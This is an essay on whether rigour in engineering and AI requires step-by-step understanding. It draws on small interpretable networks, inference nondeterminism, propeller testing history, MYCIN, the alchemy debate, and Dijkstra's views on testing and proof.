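# Step-by-step understanding as the standard of rigour in engineering and science, and its critics

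## What the assumption says and the terms it depends on

Rigour, in engineering and science, is the discipline that gives people grounds to trust a result. Many engineers and scientists think it requires step-by-step understanding, meaning that someone can break a method into explicit steps and check each one. A geometry proof meets this standard, and so does a payroll program that follows written rules. Critics answer that medicine and aviation have long relied on methods that were shown to work in trials and use before anyone could explain them. Machine learning has made the dispute more pressing because its programs get their behaviour from training on data, not from rules a person wrote. Such programs now do work where mistakes can have serious consequences, and nobody can tell how they do it by reading them.

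The assumption is a claim about evidence. It holds that nobody should rely on a method until a person can give a decomposed explanation of it, meaning one that breaks the system into parts and steps small enough to check one by one. In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) defends a modern version, in which the reliability of a model cannot be assessed by statistics alone and the model must also be interpretable. The argument rests on an old point in philosophy of science, that infinitely many models fit any finite set of data, and models that agree on every case so far can disagree about the next. Any estimate of error therefore depends on assumptions that the data cannot supply, and Scorzato argues that the complexity of large neural networks makes those assumptions hard to judge.

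The assumption runs together three properties:

- The system is deterministic: it gives the same output every time for the same input and starting state.
- Its steps are explicit and checkable: someone can write each one down and confirm that the machine carried it out correctly.
- A person understands why it works, well enough to predict how it will handle inputs that nobody has tried.

In a neural network, one of the three can be present without the others. In a payroll program they usually occur together, so it is easy to take one as proof of the others.

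### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers by repeatedly multiplying, adding and applying a simple cut-off. The multipliers are its weights, or parameters, and an automatic training process normally sets them. *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, includes one with ten weights that researchers set by hand. Its task is to read two numbers and indicate which is smaller.

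The network keeps two internal values, A and B, which both start at zero. For each number x that it reads, it replaces them with

new A = max(0, x − A + B)

new B = max(0, −x + A − B)

After the second number, it computes a score of A − B for the first position and B − A for the second. The position with the higher score is the answer.

If the input is 3, 5, then after the 3, A is 3 and B is 0. After the 5, A is 5 − 3 + 0 = 2, while B would be −5 + 3 − 0 = −2, which the cut-off raises to 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network points to the first position, where the 3 is. Anyone can check each step of this calculation and will get the same result.

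A person can also explain why this network works. After the first number, A − B equals that number, whether it is positive or negative. After the second, A − B equals the second number minus the first. The first score is therefore positive exactly when the first number is smaller. This makes the network right for every pair of unequal numbers, including those nobody will ever try, and all three properties hold.

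ARC also trained a network of the same shape in the ordinary way. It gets about 1 pair in 13,000 wrong, and the researchers could derive that error rate from the weights without running any tests. For ARC, explaining a network roughly means deducing how well it performs from its structure instead of inferring it from a sample of cases. The researchers believe they more or less fully understand a trained network with 32 weights that finds the second-largest of three numbers.

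The next larger network that ARC studied seriously has 432 weights. It finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. A person could work out one of its answers on paper in fewer than 3,000 multiplications, each as simple as those above. Among the network's 16 internal values, the researchers found one that roughly tracks the largest number so far and a few that track the largest with one number left out. They used this idea to build a somewhat bigger network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. But most of the original network's remaining values are densely entangled, and the researchers could not match them to parts of the hand-built design. They also could not go through the cases one by one, as they had with the ten-weight network, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps.

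The 3,000 multiplications explain the answer in a thin sense, and they meet the letter of the demand for a decomposed explanation. But they are a record of one answer, and no one can tell from them which of the next hundred answers will be wrong, or why about one in twenty is. An engineer who asks for an explanation usually wants each part to have a function that someone can state, and the multiplications don't provide that. Having every step without understanding the whole is also possible outside neural networks. A computer has checked every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026, though no person could read the original file through.

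Determinism is even further from understanding, as an experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows. Researchers at the AI company sent a large language model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) and in theory should have given the same answer every time. It gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

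The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A busy server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. When the researchers kept the order the same, all 1,000 answers came out identical. This change made the model slower (a test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26), and it did not help anyone explain why the model wrote what it did. A lottery drum is the reverse case, because anyone can explain why the draw is fair even though nobody can predict it.

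Current models are far larger than ARC's. According to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a 2026 language model that anyone may download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about six and a half billion times as many as the network that defeated ARC. It uses 104 billion of them for each token. A person who checked one of those parameters a second, without sleep, would need about 3,300 years to check them all. Size has not ruled out determinism, though. Amazon's release text for Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, describes the infrastructure for its main stage of training as "bitwise deterministic" (reproduced in eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*).

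### Judging a system from outside

A black box is a system that people judge by its inputs and outputs, either because they do not know how it works inside or because they do not use that knowledge as evidence. A system does not have to be secret to be a black box. All of Kimi K3's weights are public, but a buyer who judges it by its answers is treating it as a black box.

Such a buyer has to rely on measured reliability, which is how often a system performs correctly in tests or use under stated conditions. ARC's 95.3% holds for sequences of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, but may not hold for other kinds of sequences. A good score also doesn't show how a system works. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) compared thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks and found that networks with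 equal performance can work in very different ways inside.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people built or tested a system and those in which they use it. In the standard example, some image classifiers recognise a cow on grass much more readily than a cow on a beach, because grass was a good clue in the training pictures. Testing them on ordinary photographs of cows would not have revealed this.

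A test also needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. The ten-weight network's whole specification is that it must point to the smaller of two unequal numbers. The argument about A − B was a small example of formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification for every input the proof covers. Nobody has a specification that precise for a program that talks to the public about any subject, so there is no exact claim to prove.

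Assurance means giving someone justified confidence that a system is fit for a stated use, based on evidence others can examine. That evidence can include proofs, tests, records of past use and the opinions of experienced people. The dispute over rigour is largely about how much each should count.

### Nguyen's three kinds of rigour

Timothy Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 preprint from Google DeepMind, provides terms for describing that disagreement. Nguyen takes rigour to mean whatever disciplined methods serve a field's aims, and divides it into three kinds. Conceptual rigour is clarity about terms and starting assumptions, such as what a researcher means by "intelligence". Epistemic rigour concerns whether others can reproduce a finding, whether theory can predict it, and whether anyone can explain it. Operational rigour is the ability to build and deploy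 systems that meet a defined standard of performance, through testing, monitoring of failures and sturdy design. ARC's 432-weight network has a clear task and a well-measured accuracy, but it falls short on epistemic rigour, mainly because it lacks an explanation.

In the traditional view, operational rigour comes from epistemic rigour. Aeronautical engineers, for example, test an aircraft against constraints they already understand from theory. The link is looser in medicine, where doctors get reliable results from treatments whose mechanisms they only partly understand. Nguyen argues that in AI, operational rigour is "not derived from prior understanding; it substitutes for it."

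The substitution is possible because of how developers build these systems. They can measure a model on a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, and then optimise the next model against the same kind of measure. They can repeat this as often as they can afford and keep whatever scores better, without a theory of why it does. Doctors can't iterate on patients this way, because of practical and ethical limits. In physics and traditional engineering, people improve a design by hand, guided by theory.

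Nguyen does not claim that AI has no science. Researchers can forecast one broad measure of a model's error from its size and the amount of data and computing power used to train it, and those forecasts have held across many orders of magnitude. But they come with little explanation and do not cover the questions an approver would ask, such as which inputs will make the model fail.

The substitution claim is a persuasive account of how deep learning advanced, but it doesn't show that the substitute is as good as the original, and Nguyen doesn't think it always is. Language models still produce made-up information, and users can still get around their safeguards with the right prompts. For alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend, Nguyen instead puts concepts and understanding ahead of performance. Alignment is partly about what a system must *not*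 do, including in situations unlike its training. Nguyen considers good benchmark results insufficient evidence that powerful systems, where the possible harm is greatest, will meet that requirement.

### Three views and one decision

Three answers to the problem recur in the literature. The first is to require steps that a person can inspect, and to bar systems that lack them from any use where failure would be serious. The second is to judge a method by its measured performance, whether or not anyone can explain how it works. Philosophers call this position computational reliabilism when the method is carried out by a computer. The third is that written rules and test scores matter less than people suppose, because any successful practice depends heavily on experienced judgement.

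Suppose a hospital official must choose between two programs for finding tumours on scans. One follows a dozen written rules. The other is a neural network that missed fewer tumours in trials, but nobody can explain its answers. An official who insists on inspectable steps will choose the rules and accept that they miss more tumours. One who goes by performance will choose the network, and then has to ask how many scans the trials included and whether the trial patients resemble the hospital's own. An official who trusts experience will want to hear from radiologists who have worked with each program, and will let them overrule whichever one the hospital uses, even though no outsider can fully audit their judgement.

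The choice matters less where someone can check each result independently. As Scorzato points out, a network that proposes new drugs or materials only speeds up a search, and reliability depends on the later check. Such checks don't solve the problem in safety-critical systems that must act in real time, or where the important number is how many cases the system missed. The network that reads scans is an example of the second case, because a biopsy can confirm a tumour it flags, but patients it clears don't get biopsies.

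## How explicit rules became the mark of rigour, and how AI moved away from them

The view that engineers should be able to calculate how something will behave before relying on it became standard in American engineering schools only in the mid-twentieth century. Before that, engineers often worked from careful measurements of things nobody could calculate well. One example is the propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926, which Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, made famous.

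### Propellers without an adequate theory

Aircraft designers in the First World War had to match a propeller to an engine and an airframe, but they could not predict a blade's performance accurately enough from theory. Durand and Lesley measured it instead, testing 125 propellers under a $4,000 contract from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA (Painter, 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*).

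Vincenti calls their method parameter variation. An engineer repeatedly measures a device's performance while systematically changing the features that define it or the conditions in which it works. Durand describes the first series in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*. He chose five features of a blade. One was pitch, the distance a propeller would travel in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood, and he gave it three values. The others were the blade's width, its outline, its cross-section and how its pitch varied from hub to tip, with two values each. He then had a model made for every combination, a total of 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 propellers, each three feet across and shaped by hand from sugar pine.

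Every model in the first series had a partner that differed from it in a single feature, so a designer could see the effect of changing one thing at a time, which is how people often describe this method. The series was more thorough than that description suggests, and a designer could also see whether widening a blade had the same effect at a low pitch as at a high one.

Each model then went into a wind tunnel, usually at wind speeds of about 30 and 40 miles per hour. The experimenters ran it at a range of rotation speeds and recorded its thrust and the twisting force needed to turn it, along with the wind speed and the density of the air. To make the results useful for full-size aircraft, Durand plotted them against a ratio that has no units:

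V / (N × D)

V is the forward speed, N the number of turns per second and D the diameter. Two propellers of the same shape with the same value of V/ND meet the air at the same angles, whatever their size. Their performance, once adjusted for size, speed and air density, should therefore follow the same curve. Durand checked this with four sizes of one design, from 30 to 48 inches across, and the curves almost coincided.

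His worked example is an eight-foot propeller of the first design, turning 20 times a second on an aeroplane flying at 72 miles per hour, 3,000 feet up. That speed is 105.6 feet per second, so the ratio is 105.6 / (20 × 8) = 0.66. The designer finds 0.66 on the chart for that model, reads off two coefficients and scales them up, without having to know why the blade produces the thrust it does. The propeller will give 347 pounds of thrust, need about 90 horsepower and have an efficiency of 74%.

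Engineers did have a rough theory of propellers, which treated each slice of a blade as a small wing and added up the forces on all the slices. In *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, Durand and Lesley applied it to 80 propellers they had already tested. The calculation needed several corrections, for example because air speeds up before it reaches the blades, but no generally accepted theory gave their size. Durand and Lesley left the corrections out and hoped the errors would form a pattern simple enough to correct afterwards, but they found no such pattern. The calculated power coefficient was off by 7.6% on average, and it was too low about as often as it was too high. They concluded that the theory in this form was good only for rough estimates and comparisons.

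Durand and Lesley also checked whether the tunnel results held in the air. In 1924 Lesley tested five full-size propellers in flight, and *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model Tests* compared the results with those for matching models. Efficiency was close, but thrust and power were 6 to 10% higher in flight. They could measure this distribution shift because they had tested under both conditions. The measurement was rough, because the engine seems to have lost about 3.5% of its power during the trials, and uncertainty about the angle of flight could cause an error of as much as 4% in the thrust.

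Painter notes that designers used the catalogue of results for many years. Theorists used it too. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, a NACA study that looks for the mechanism behind the measurements, reports that the speed of the air behind a propeller increases linearly with the speed of the blade tips across normal flight conditions. The slope depends mainly on the width of the blades. Vincenti thought that engineers had produced their own kind of knowledge in work like this. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti*, he had said the same about the builders of the Britannia Bridge in Wales, whose results he considered quite different from a scientist's theoretical insights.

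The tests are good evidence that people can build dependable machines from measurements they can't fully explain, but they are a weaker precedent for trusting a neural network on its test scores. Durand could describe a blade with a handful of numbers, and a slightly wider blade behaves only slightly differently, so a designer could safely estimate the performance of shapes between the tested ones. Inputs to a neural network don't allow such estimates because, as Nguyen points out, changes to a picture that are too small for a person to see can make a network misclassify it with confidence.

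### The turn to engineering science

Durand himself helped move American engineering away from cut-and-try methods, and later edited the six-volume *Aerodynamic Theory*. But the larger change came through the engineering schools. Seely (1999), in *The other re-engineering of engineering education, 1900-1965*, traces its beginnings after 1920 to engineers born and educated in Europe, among them Stephen Timoshenko, Theodore von Kármán and Harald Westergaard. They brought a more mathematical tradition to schools that had taught a good deal of shop work and drawing. After 1945, Solomon Cady Hollister of Cornell and Eric Walker of Penn State led the push to change the curriculum.

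They succeeded partly because of federal funding. An abstract of Seely's research, posted on the research-grant database Grantome, links the arrival of that funding to a gradual move from hands-on instruction with tools and machinery towards calculus, physics and research. The war also helped, because physicists had played leading parts in developing radar and the atomic bomb, and many educators concluded that engineers with practical training were not ready for such work.

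The best-known statement of the new programme is the 1955 report of an American Society for Engineering Education committee led by Linton Grinter. The committee had based its 1954 interim report on feedback from groups at 122 institutions. The final report recommended that about a quarter of an engineering degree go to mathematics and basic science, another quarter to "engineering sciences" such as thermodynamics, fluid mechanics and the mechanics of solids, and about a quarter to engineering analysis and design together. It also recommended dropping courses that mainly taught vocational skills. Two years later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and it became much easier to argue for more science.

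At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Gordon Brown's department of electrical engineering replaced its courses on direct-current machinery and power-plant design with more science. The idea was unpopular in the early 1950s, especially among power engineers, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Big Ferment in Engineering Education*. Seely adds that the reformers' original plans changed as colleges put them into practice. By the 1960s a common complaint was that graduates could analyse a design but not produce one.

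The new training taught engineers to base their trust in a machine first on deriving its behaviour from equations, with tests as a check. Fields that still relied on trial and error began to look immature. The philosopher Donald Schön later attacked this way of thinking as "technical rationality". Laboratories never worked by theory alone, though. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti, who had run one of the country's first two large supersonic wind tunnels, recalls a study from 1946 to 1948 that combined measurement with theoretical analysis for a family of 19 wings.

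### Programs that could state their rules

Artificial intelligence got its name in the same decade. The proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 rested on a conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The proposal contained no definition of intelligence, as Nguyen notes, and its purpose was to raise money. But the conjecture suited a generation that expected to understand a thing before building it. If someone could describe a skill exactly, a programmer could write the description as a program and run it.

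The conjecture also covered learning, so there was a second way to satisfy it. A programmer can describe exactly how a machine should adjust itself in response to examples without being able to describe the skill it ends up with. Modern neural networks are built this way. For the first few decades, most of the field's prestige went to describing the skills themselves.

Expert systems were its main practical product. They were rule-based systems, meaning programs that follow rules people wrote down explicitly, usually after interviewing specialists. MYCIN, which a team at Stanford built in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify serious infections and recommend antibiotics. One rule was that if an organism is round, grows in chains and takes up a certain stain, there is suggestive evidence (0.7 on a scale that runs up to 1) that it is a streptococcus. When MYCIN asked a question,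 a doctor could type "WHY" and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply. The 0.7 was less transparent than the rest, because it recorded how strongly an expert believed the inference and was not based on a count of cases.

Victor Yu and colleagues published a blind test of MYCIN in 1979, in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*. They took ten cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each. Nine came from MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. The tenth was the treatment the patient had received. Eight outside specialists judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who or what had written them.

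| Source of the prescriptions | Ratings of "acceptable" |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% |
| Medical student | 30% |

MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable organism. The test supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as experts for the one disease tested, but not that it was better. The gap between MYCIN and the best specialist was two of the 80 ratings each received, from a sample of ten cases. The judges rated prescriptions on paper and had no outcomes for patients on those treatments. They plainly disagreed a good deal about the right treatment, since even the top score was only 65%.

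The strongest evidence for one of the most inspectable programs of its time therefore came from a black-box test, in which the judges never saw its rules.

No hospital adopted MYCIN for routine care, even though its rules were readable and it had scored well. A consultation could take half an hour of typing because the program had no link to patients' records. It ran on a large shared research computer of a kind hospitals didn't have, and it covered only a few kinds of infection. Nobody had settled who would be responsible if its advice did harm.

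People could trace precisely what rule-based programs did, which in Nguyen's terms gave the programs strong epistemic rigour, but they performed poorly outside carefully limited settings. Adding rules to cover the exceptions made the programs harder to maintain, and experts left much of what they knew unsaid in the interviews.

### Neats, scruffies and the problem of specification

AI researchers disagreed about method long before neural networks became dominant. Roger Schank, who built programs to understand stories, named the two sides in the 1970s. "Neats" wanted programs founded on logic or mathematics, so that they could prove what the programs would do. "Scruffies" combined whatever knowledge and tricks seemed to work and judged a program by how it behaved. MYCIN had explicit rules that anyone could read, but this didn't make it neat, because no one could prove that the rules together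 gave the right answer.

*Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*, a 1986 paper by the computer scientists Partridge and Wilks, defended the scruffy way of working and tried to make it respectable. They argued that software engineers had an ideal of four steps: specify the problem, prove the algorithm correct, implement it and verify the result. Edsger Dijkstra, the best-known advocate of such proofs, had predicted in 1972 that programmers would be building nearly bug-free systems before the end of the decade. Working programmers skipped the proof, but they still expected a complete specification and expected every run of the program to be clearly right or wrong.

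Partridge and Wilks argued that even that weaker standard requires a clearly bounded problem, and that natural language has no clear bounds. Ordinary speakers can produce a meaningful sentence outside any set a linguist writes down, and they do so every day without effort. A sentence also doesn't always have one correct reading for a program to find, since several may be more or less adequate in the context. Partridge and Wilks also knew of no striking example of a basic AI program that people trusted because somebody had proved it correct.

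They proposed a cycle of run, understand, debug and edit that aimed for adequacy rather than correctness. They wanted to turn this from hacking into a discipline, with methods for working out a program's structure from its behaviour and for changing the program without making it steadily messier. They admitted that a version that gave reliable and maintainable programs was "not close at hand".

The paper also has a half-joking ranking of six standards for an acceptable program, from formal proof at the top down to the kind of demonstration program shown at AI conferences. People at each level think nothing below their own is acceptable. The ranking illustrates how some apparent arguments about rigour are actually about status.

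Partridge and Wilks were right about specification, since programs that converse in English still have none forty years later. But AI also departed from the cycle they recommended, which included the step "understand". A programmer was supposed to find out why a program had failed and then edit the part responsible. Neural network developers can seldom do that, and more often change the data or the training and measure performance again.

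### Statistics and the bitter lesson

Speech recognition was among the first areas of AI to give up hand-written rules. From the 1970s, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM treated it as a problem of probability. Their program used recordings to estimate how likely each sound was to follow another, and how likely each word was to produce a given sound. These estimates replaced written rules about how English sounds combine.

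The same group applied the idea to translation in the late 1980s. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the largest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor is the probability that someone would write e in English, which the program could estimate from English text. The second is the probability that a translator who started from e would produce f, which the group estimated from the records of the Canadian parliament, kept in both languages. By Bayes' theorem, the sentence that maximises the product of these factors is the most probable English source of f. The method contains no grammar rules or definitions of words.

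An anonymous reviewer for a 1988 conference dismissed a paper on statistical machine translation, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science." Jelinek later published the review. The conference accepted the paper, and statistical methods came to dominate machine translation over the next two decades. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described a similar split in his own field between "two cultures" of modelling.

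A person could derive the formula and check every step of the arithmetic, so the change was not simply from clear methods to obscure ones. But large tables of estimated probabilities, which no linguist would have written, had replaced the explicit account of the language.

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), drew a general claim from this history in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that in chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers built in their own knowledge of the subject, which was satisfying and helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and a general method that could use far more computing power overtook their work. The two methods he had in mind were search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning from data. He thought researchers should stop trying to build in what they know about the contents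 of minds, because those contents are too complex to write down.

Results since then mostly support Sutton on performance. It is less clear whether large language models are a pure example of his lesson, and Sutton himself doubted it in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel because they learn from an enormous amount of human-written text. The lesson concerns which methods perform best, but a method can beat every rival on average and still fail in ways no one foresees. Sutton's essay does not address how an engineer would discover such failures before using the method.

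### The alchemy dispute

That question became public in December 2017, at the machine-learning conference then called NIPS. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said that machine learning had become alchemy while accepting an award for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht. He acknowledged that alchemists had made advances in metallurgy, dyeing and glass-making, but said they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi was content with alchemy for photo-sharing services, but researchers were now building systems for health care and public debate, and for those he wanted methods that people understood.

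One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a widely used technique that speeds up training by rescaling the numbers passing through a network. Its inventors said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in each layer's inputs as the layers before it learn. Rahimi complained that the field had accepted this explanation without evidence, and he wanted simple experiments as much as theorems.

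Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He wrote that in the history of technology, artefacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them. He also warned that insisting on theory had done harm before, when researchers abandoned neural networks for more than a decade despite good evidence that they worked.

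Later evidence on batch normalisation supported both men. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the accepted explanation by putting shifting noise back into a network after the normalisation step. The network still trained about as well, which showed that the technique was useful but the explanation was mistaken. LeCun could point out that engineers had lost little by using it in the meantime, though Rahimi could answer that this simple experiment had been possible for three years before anyone published it.

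The steam engine is the best of LeCun's historical examples. Thomas Newcomen had a working engine by 1712, and Sadi Carnot's founding work on thermodynamics came out in 1824. But Newcomen relied on earlier experiments with vacuums and air pressure, and the long delay in understanding did harm. Steamboat boilers exploded so often that in 1852 the United States Congress strengthened its rules on inspection and pressure tests. In 1865 an explosion aboard the *Sultana* still killed more than 1,000 people.

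The aeroplane is a weaker example. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without a mature theory of lift, but they designed their aircraft using measurements from about 200 small wing shapes they had tested in a home-made wind tunnel two years earlier. They worked much as Durand did later, rather than simply trying designs until one flew.

The telescope is the weakest of the three because theory was only a few years behind the instrument. Dutch spectacle-makers were producing telescopes by 1608, and in 1611 Johannes Kepler published an account of how their lenses form an image. The theory came quickly because scholars had studied the bending of light for centuries. Kepler also described a better design that nobody is known to have built at the time, so in that respect theory moved ahead of practice.

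These cases show that people can build valuable things before they can explain them, so understanding need not always come first. But they are a selection of successes. Doctors also confidently used many treatments for centuries, such as routine bloodletting, that did more harm than good. The Wrights lacked an adequate theory too, but they differed from these doctors by taking measurements.

By 2026 both sides had gained some support. LeCun expected theory to follow, and it partly has. Nguyen points to mathematical work on extremely wide networks that predicts how training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, should change as a model grows. Developers can use it to find good settings on a small model and apply them to a large one. Recent work treats such results as the beginning of a scientific theory of how networks learn.

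But Nguyen thinks the charge of alchemy rests on more than missing theory. Doctors and neuroscientists also work with incomplete explanations, and nobody calls them alchemists. They can usually say which level a question belongs to, such as the cell or the organ. With a neural network, it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from single neurons, whole layers, the training process or the data.

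The theory developed so far is mostly about training, but Rahimi was worried about systems in use, where large gaps in theory remain. Researchers still have no generally reliable way to tell when an input is so unlike the training data that a network's answer should not be trusted.

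## The case for requiring steps that can be inspected

People who want inspectable steps have long argued that tests cover only the inputs somebody chose, while a person who can follow how a program works can also reason about inputs nobody has tried. The argument about A − B, for example, covered untried inputs to the ten-weight network.

### Dijkstra's multiplier

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) asks how anyone could know that a multiplication circuit in his university's computer worked. The circuit multiplied two 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years.

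The circuit would multiply almost none of those pairs in use. But nobody knew in advance which ones it would multiply, and a programmer who writes "the product of x and y" wants to stop thinking about particular values. The circuit therefore has to be right for every pair, while a tester can try only a sample, which may leave out whole classes of difficult pairs. Dijkstra wrote that testing can reveal bugs but never show their absence, and he concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the mechanism's structure rather than treat it as a black box.

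The problem gets worse as programs grow. If a program has N parts and each is correct with probability p, the chance that all of them are correct is roughly pᴺ. With a thousand parts, each 99.9% likely to be correct, that chance is about 37%.

Dijkstra's claim that testing can't show the absence of bugs is a slight overstatement. The newsletter article *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if there are few enough of them. The argument still holds for most useful programs, because they have too many inputs to try.

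Dijkstra did not expect programmers to prove every line either. After a long proof that one simple loop works, he admitted that its pomp and length infuriated him too. He thought experienced programmers rely on facts about familiar constructions that they convinced themselves of long ago. He asked them to build programs whose structure makes such reasoning possible.

### Small changes with large effects

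Engineers often fill the gaps between tests by assuming that similar conditions give similar results, as Durand did with propeller blades. If a bridge carries 10 tonnes safely and then 20, they assume it will also carry 15. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains why this reasoning fails for software. David Parnas had sat on a panel advising the United States government on computing for its planned missile shield, the "Star Wars" programme. He resigned in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays on why nobody would be able to trust the shield's software.

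Most traditional engineering products are analog, and continuous functions describe how they behave. Within the normal operating range, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. Outside that range, a small change can have a large effect, as when an overloaded column suddenly buckles, so engineers have to know where the range ends. Digital systems jump between separate states. Early ones had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has far more, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively one at a time. Software has a huge number of states and little of this repetition.

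Dijkstra made the same point in 1988, in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*. People test a hammer for a range of nails by trying it on the smallest and the largest, and if it works on both, they trust it for the sizes in between. But in a program, changing a single bit can have drastic consequences. *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable* defends this claim against a challenge. Simple arithmetic supports it, since flipping 32 bits can take an ordinary 32-bit number from 0 to about 4.3 billion, so at least one of those flips must change it by 134 million or more.

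Like bridges, most neural networks respond continuously to changes in their inputs, but their outputs can change so steeply that continuity is little help to a tester. For example, a change too small for people to see can make an image classifier mislabel a picture.

Parnas considered rule-based AI dangerous because its builders added a rule whenever they found a case the old ones didn't handle. This made the programs' behaviour hard to predict, and he trusted them even less than badly structured conventional programs. By this standard, a person has to be able to reason about what all the rules do together, as well as read each one.

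### Two lines of code

One of Dijkstra's own examples shows what such reasoning looks like. It is a step of the kind a computer uses for long division:

dd := dd / 2

if dd ≤ r then r := r − dd

The first line halves dd. The second subtracts the new dd from r, but only if dd is no larger than r. A precondition is what must be true before the program runs, and a postcondition is what must be true afterwards. Here both require r to be at least 0 and less than dd.

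Suppose the precondition holds. After the halving, r is less than twice the new dd. If dd is no larger than r, the program subtracts it, leaving r at least 0 and less than dd. If dd is larger than r, the program leaves r alone, and r is already less than dd. The postcondition therefore holds for every pair of numbers that meets the precondition.

Now suppose a programmer types < instead of ≤. A tester sets dd to 1,000, so that r can be any whole number from 0 to 999, and tries six values:

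| Starting r | Final r with ≤ | Final r with < |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 499 | 499 | 499 |
| 501 | 1 | 1 |
| 750 | 250 | 250 |
| 999 | 499 | 499 |

Both versions pass because every result is below 500, the new value of dd. Only a starting value of 500 exposes the mistake. The correct program reduces it to 0, but the faulty one leaves it at 500, which is not less than dd. A tester who picked 100 different values at random would miss the mistake nine times out of ten.

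An experienced tester would probably try 500, because programmers often make mistakes at boundaries. But the tester would most naturally find the boundary by reading the second line, which is no longer black-box testing. The mistake would stop anyone who attempted the proof, because with < the second case shows only that r is less than *or equal to* dd.

The proof has its own weakness, since it assumes that dd / 2 is exactly half of dd. Many programming languages drop the fraction when dividing whole numbers, so 7 / 2 gives 3. If dd starts at 7 and r at 6, both become 3, and the postcondition fails even with the correct ≤. A single test with an odd number could have revealed this.

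### Random programs against compilers

In *Structured programming*, Dijkstra concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text. But a compiler must translate that text into machine instructions before a computer can run it, and a mistake in the translation can make the program behave incorrectly even if the proof is sound. Compilers are therefore a good test of whether proof produces better software.

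*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years of looking for bugs in compilers for the programming language C. The researchers' tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. The C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, so Csmith has to write programs whose results don't depend on any of them. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the majority, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong.

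"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The bugs included 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used free compilers. Of these, 29 in GCC and 66 in LLVM produced wrong code, and the rest were crashes. The GCC bugs were mostly in the optimiser, which rewrites a program to make it faster.

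One compiler, CompCert, did much better. It is formally verified, which means that a computer has checked a proof that, if the original C program has a defined meaning, the translated program behaves in the same way. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in its front end, which reads the C program and which the proof did not then cover. One of them made CompCert treat −1 as greater than 1. Two more bugs arose because its mathematical model of the PowerPC processor set no limit on a number that must fit into 16 bits. The assembler, another program in the chain, caught those.

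Csmith found no optimiser bugs in CompCert, though it had found them in every other compiler tested. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, despite about six years of processor time spent looking for them.

Conventional compilers had also improved. In a separate experiment with a million random programs, LLVM's rate of wrong-code errors fell from 7.5% in version 2.4 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. Part of this drop came from fixing bugs that Csmith, the tool used in the experiment, had already found.

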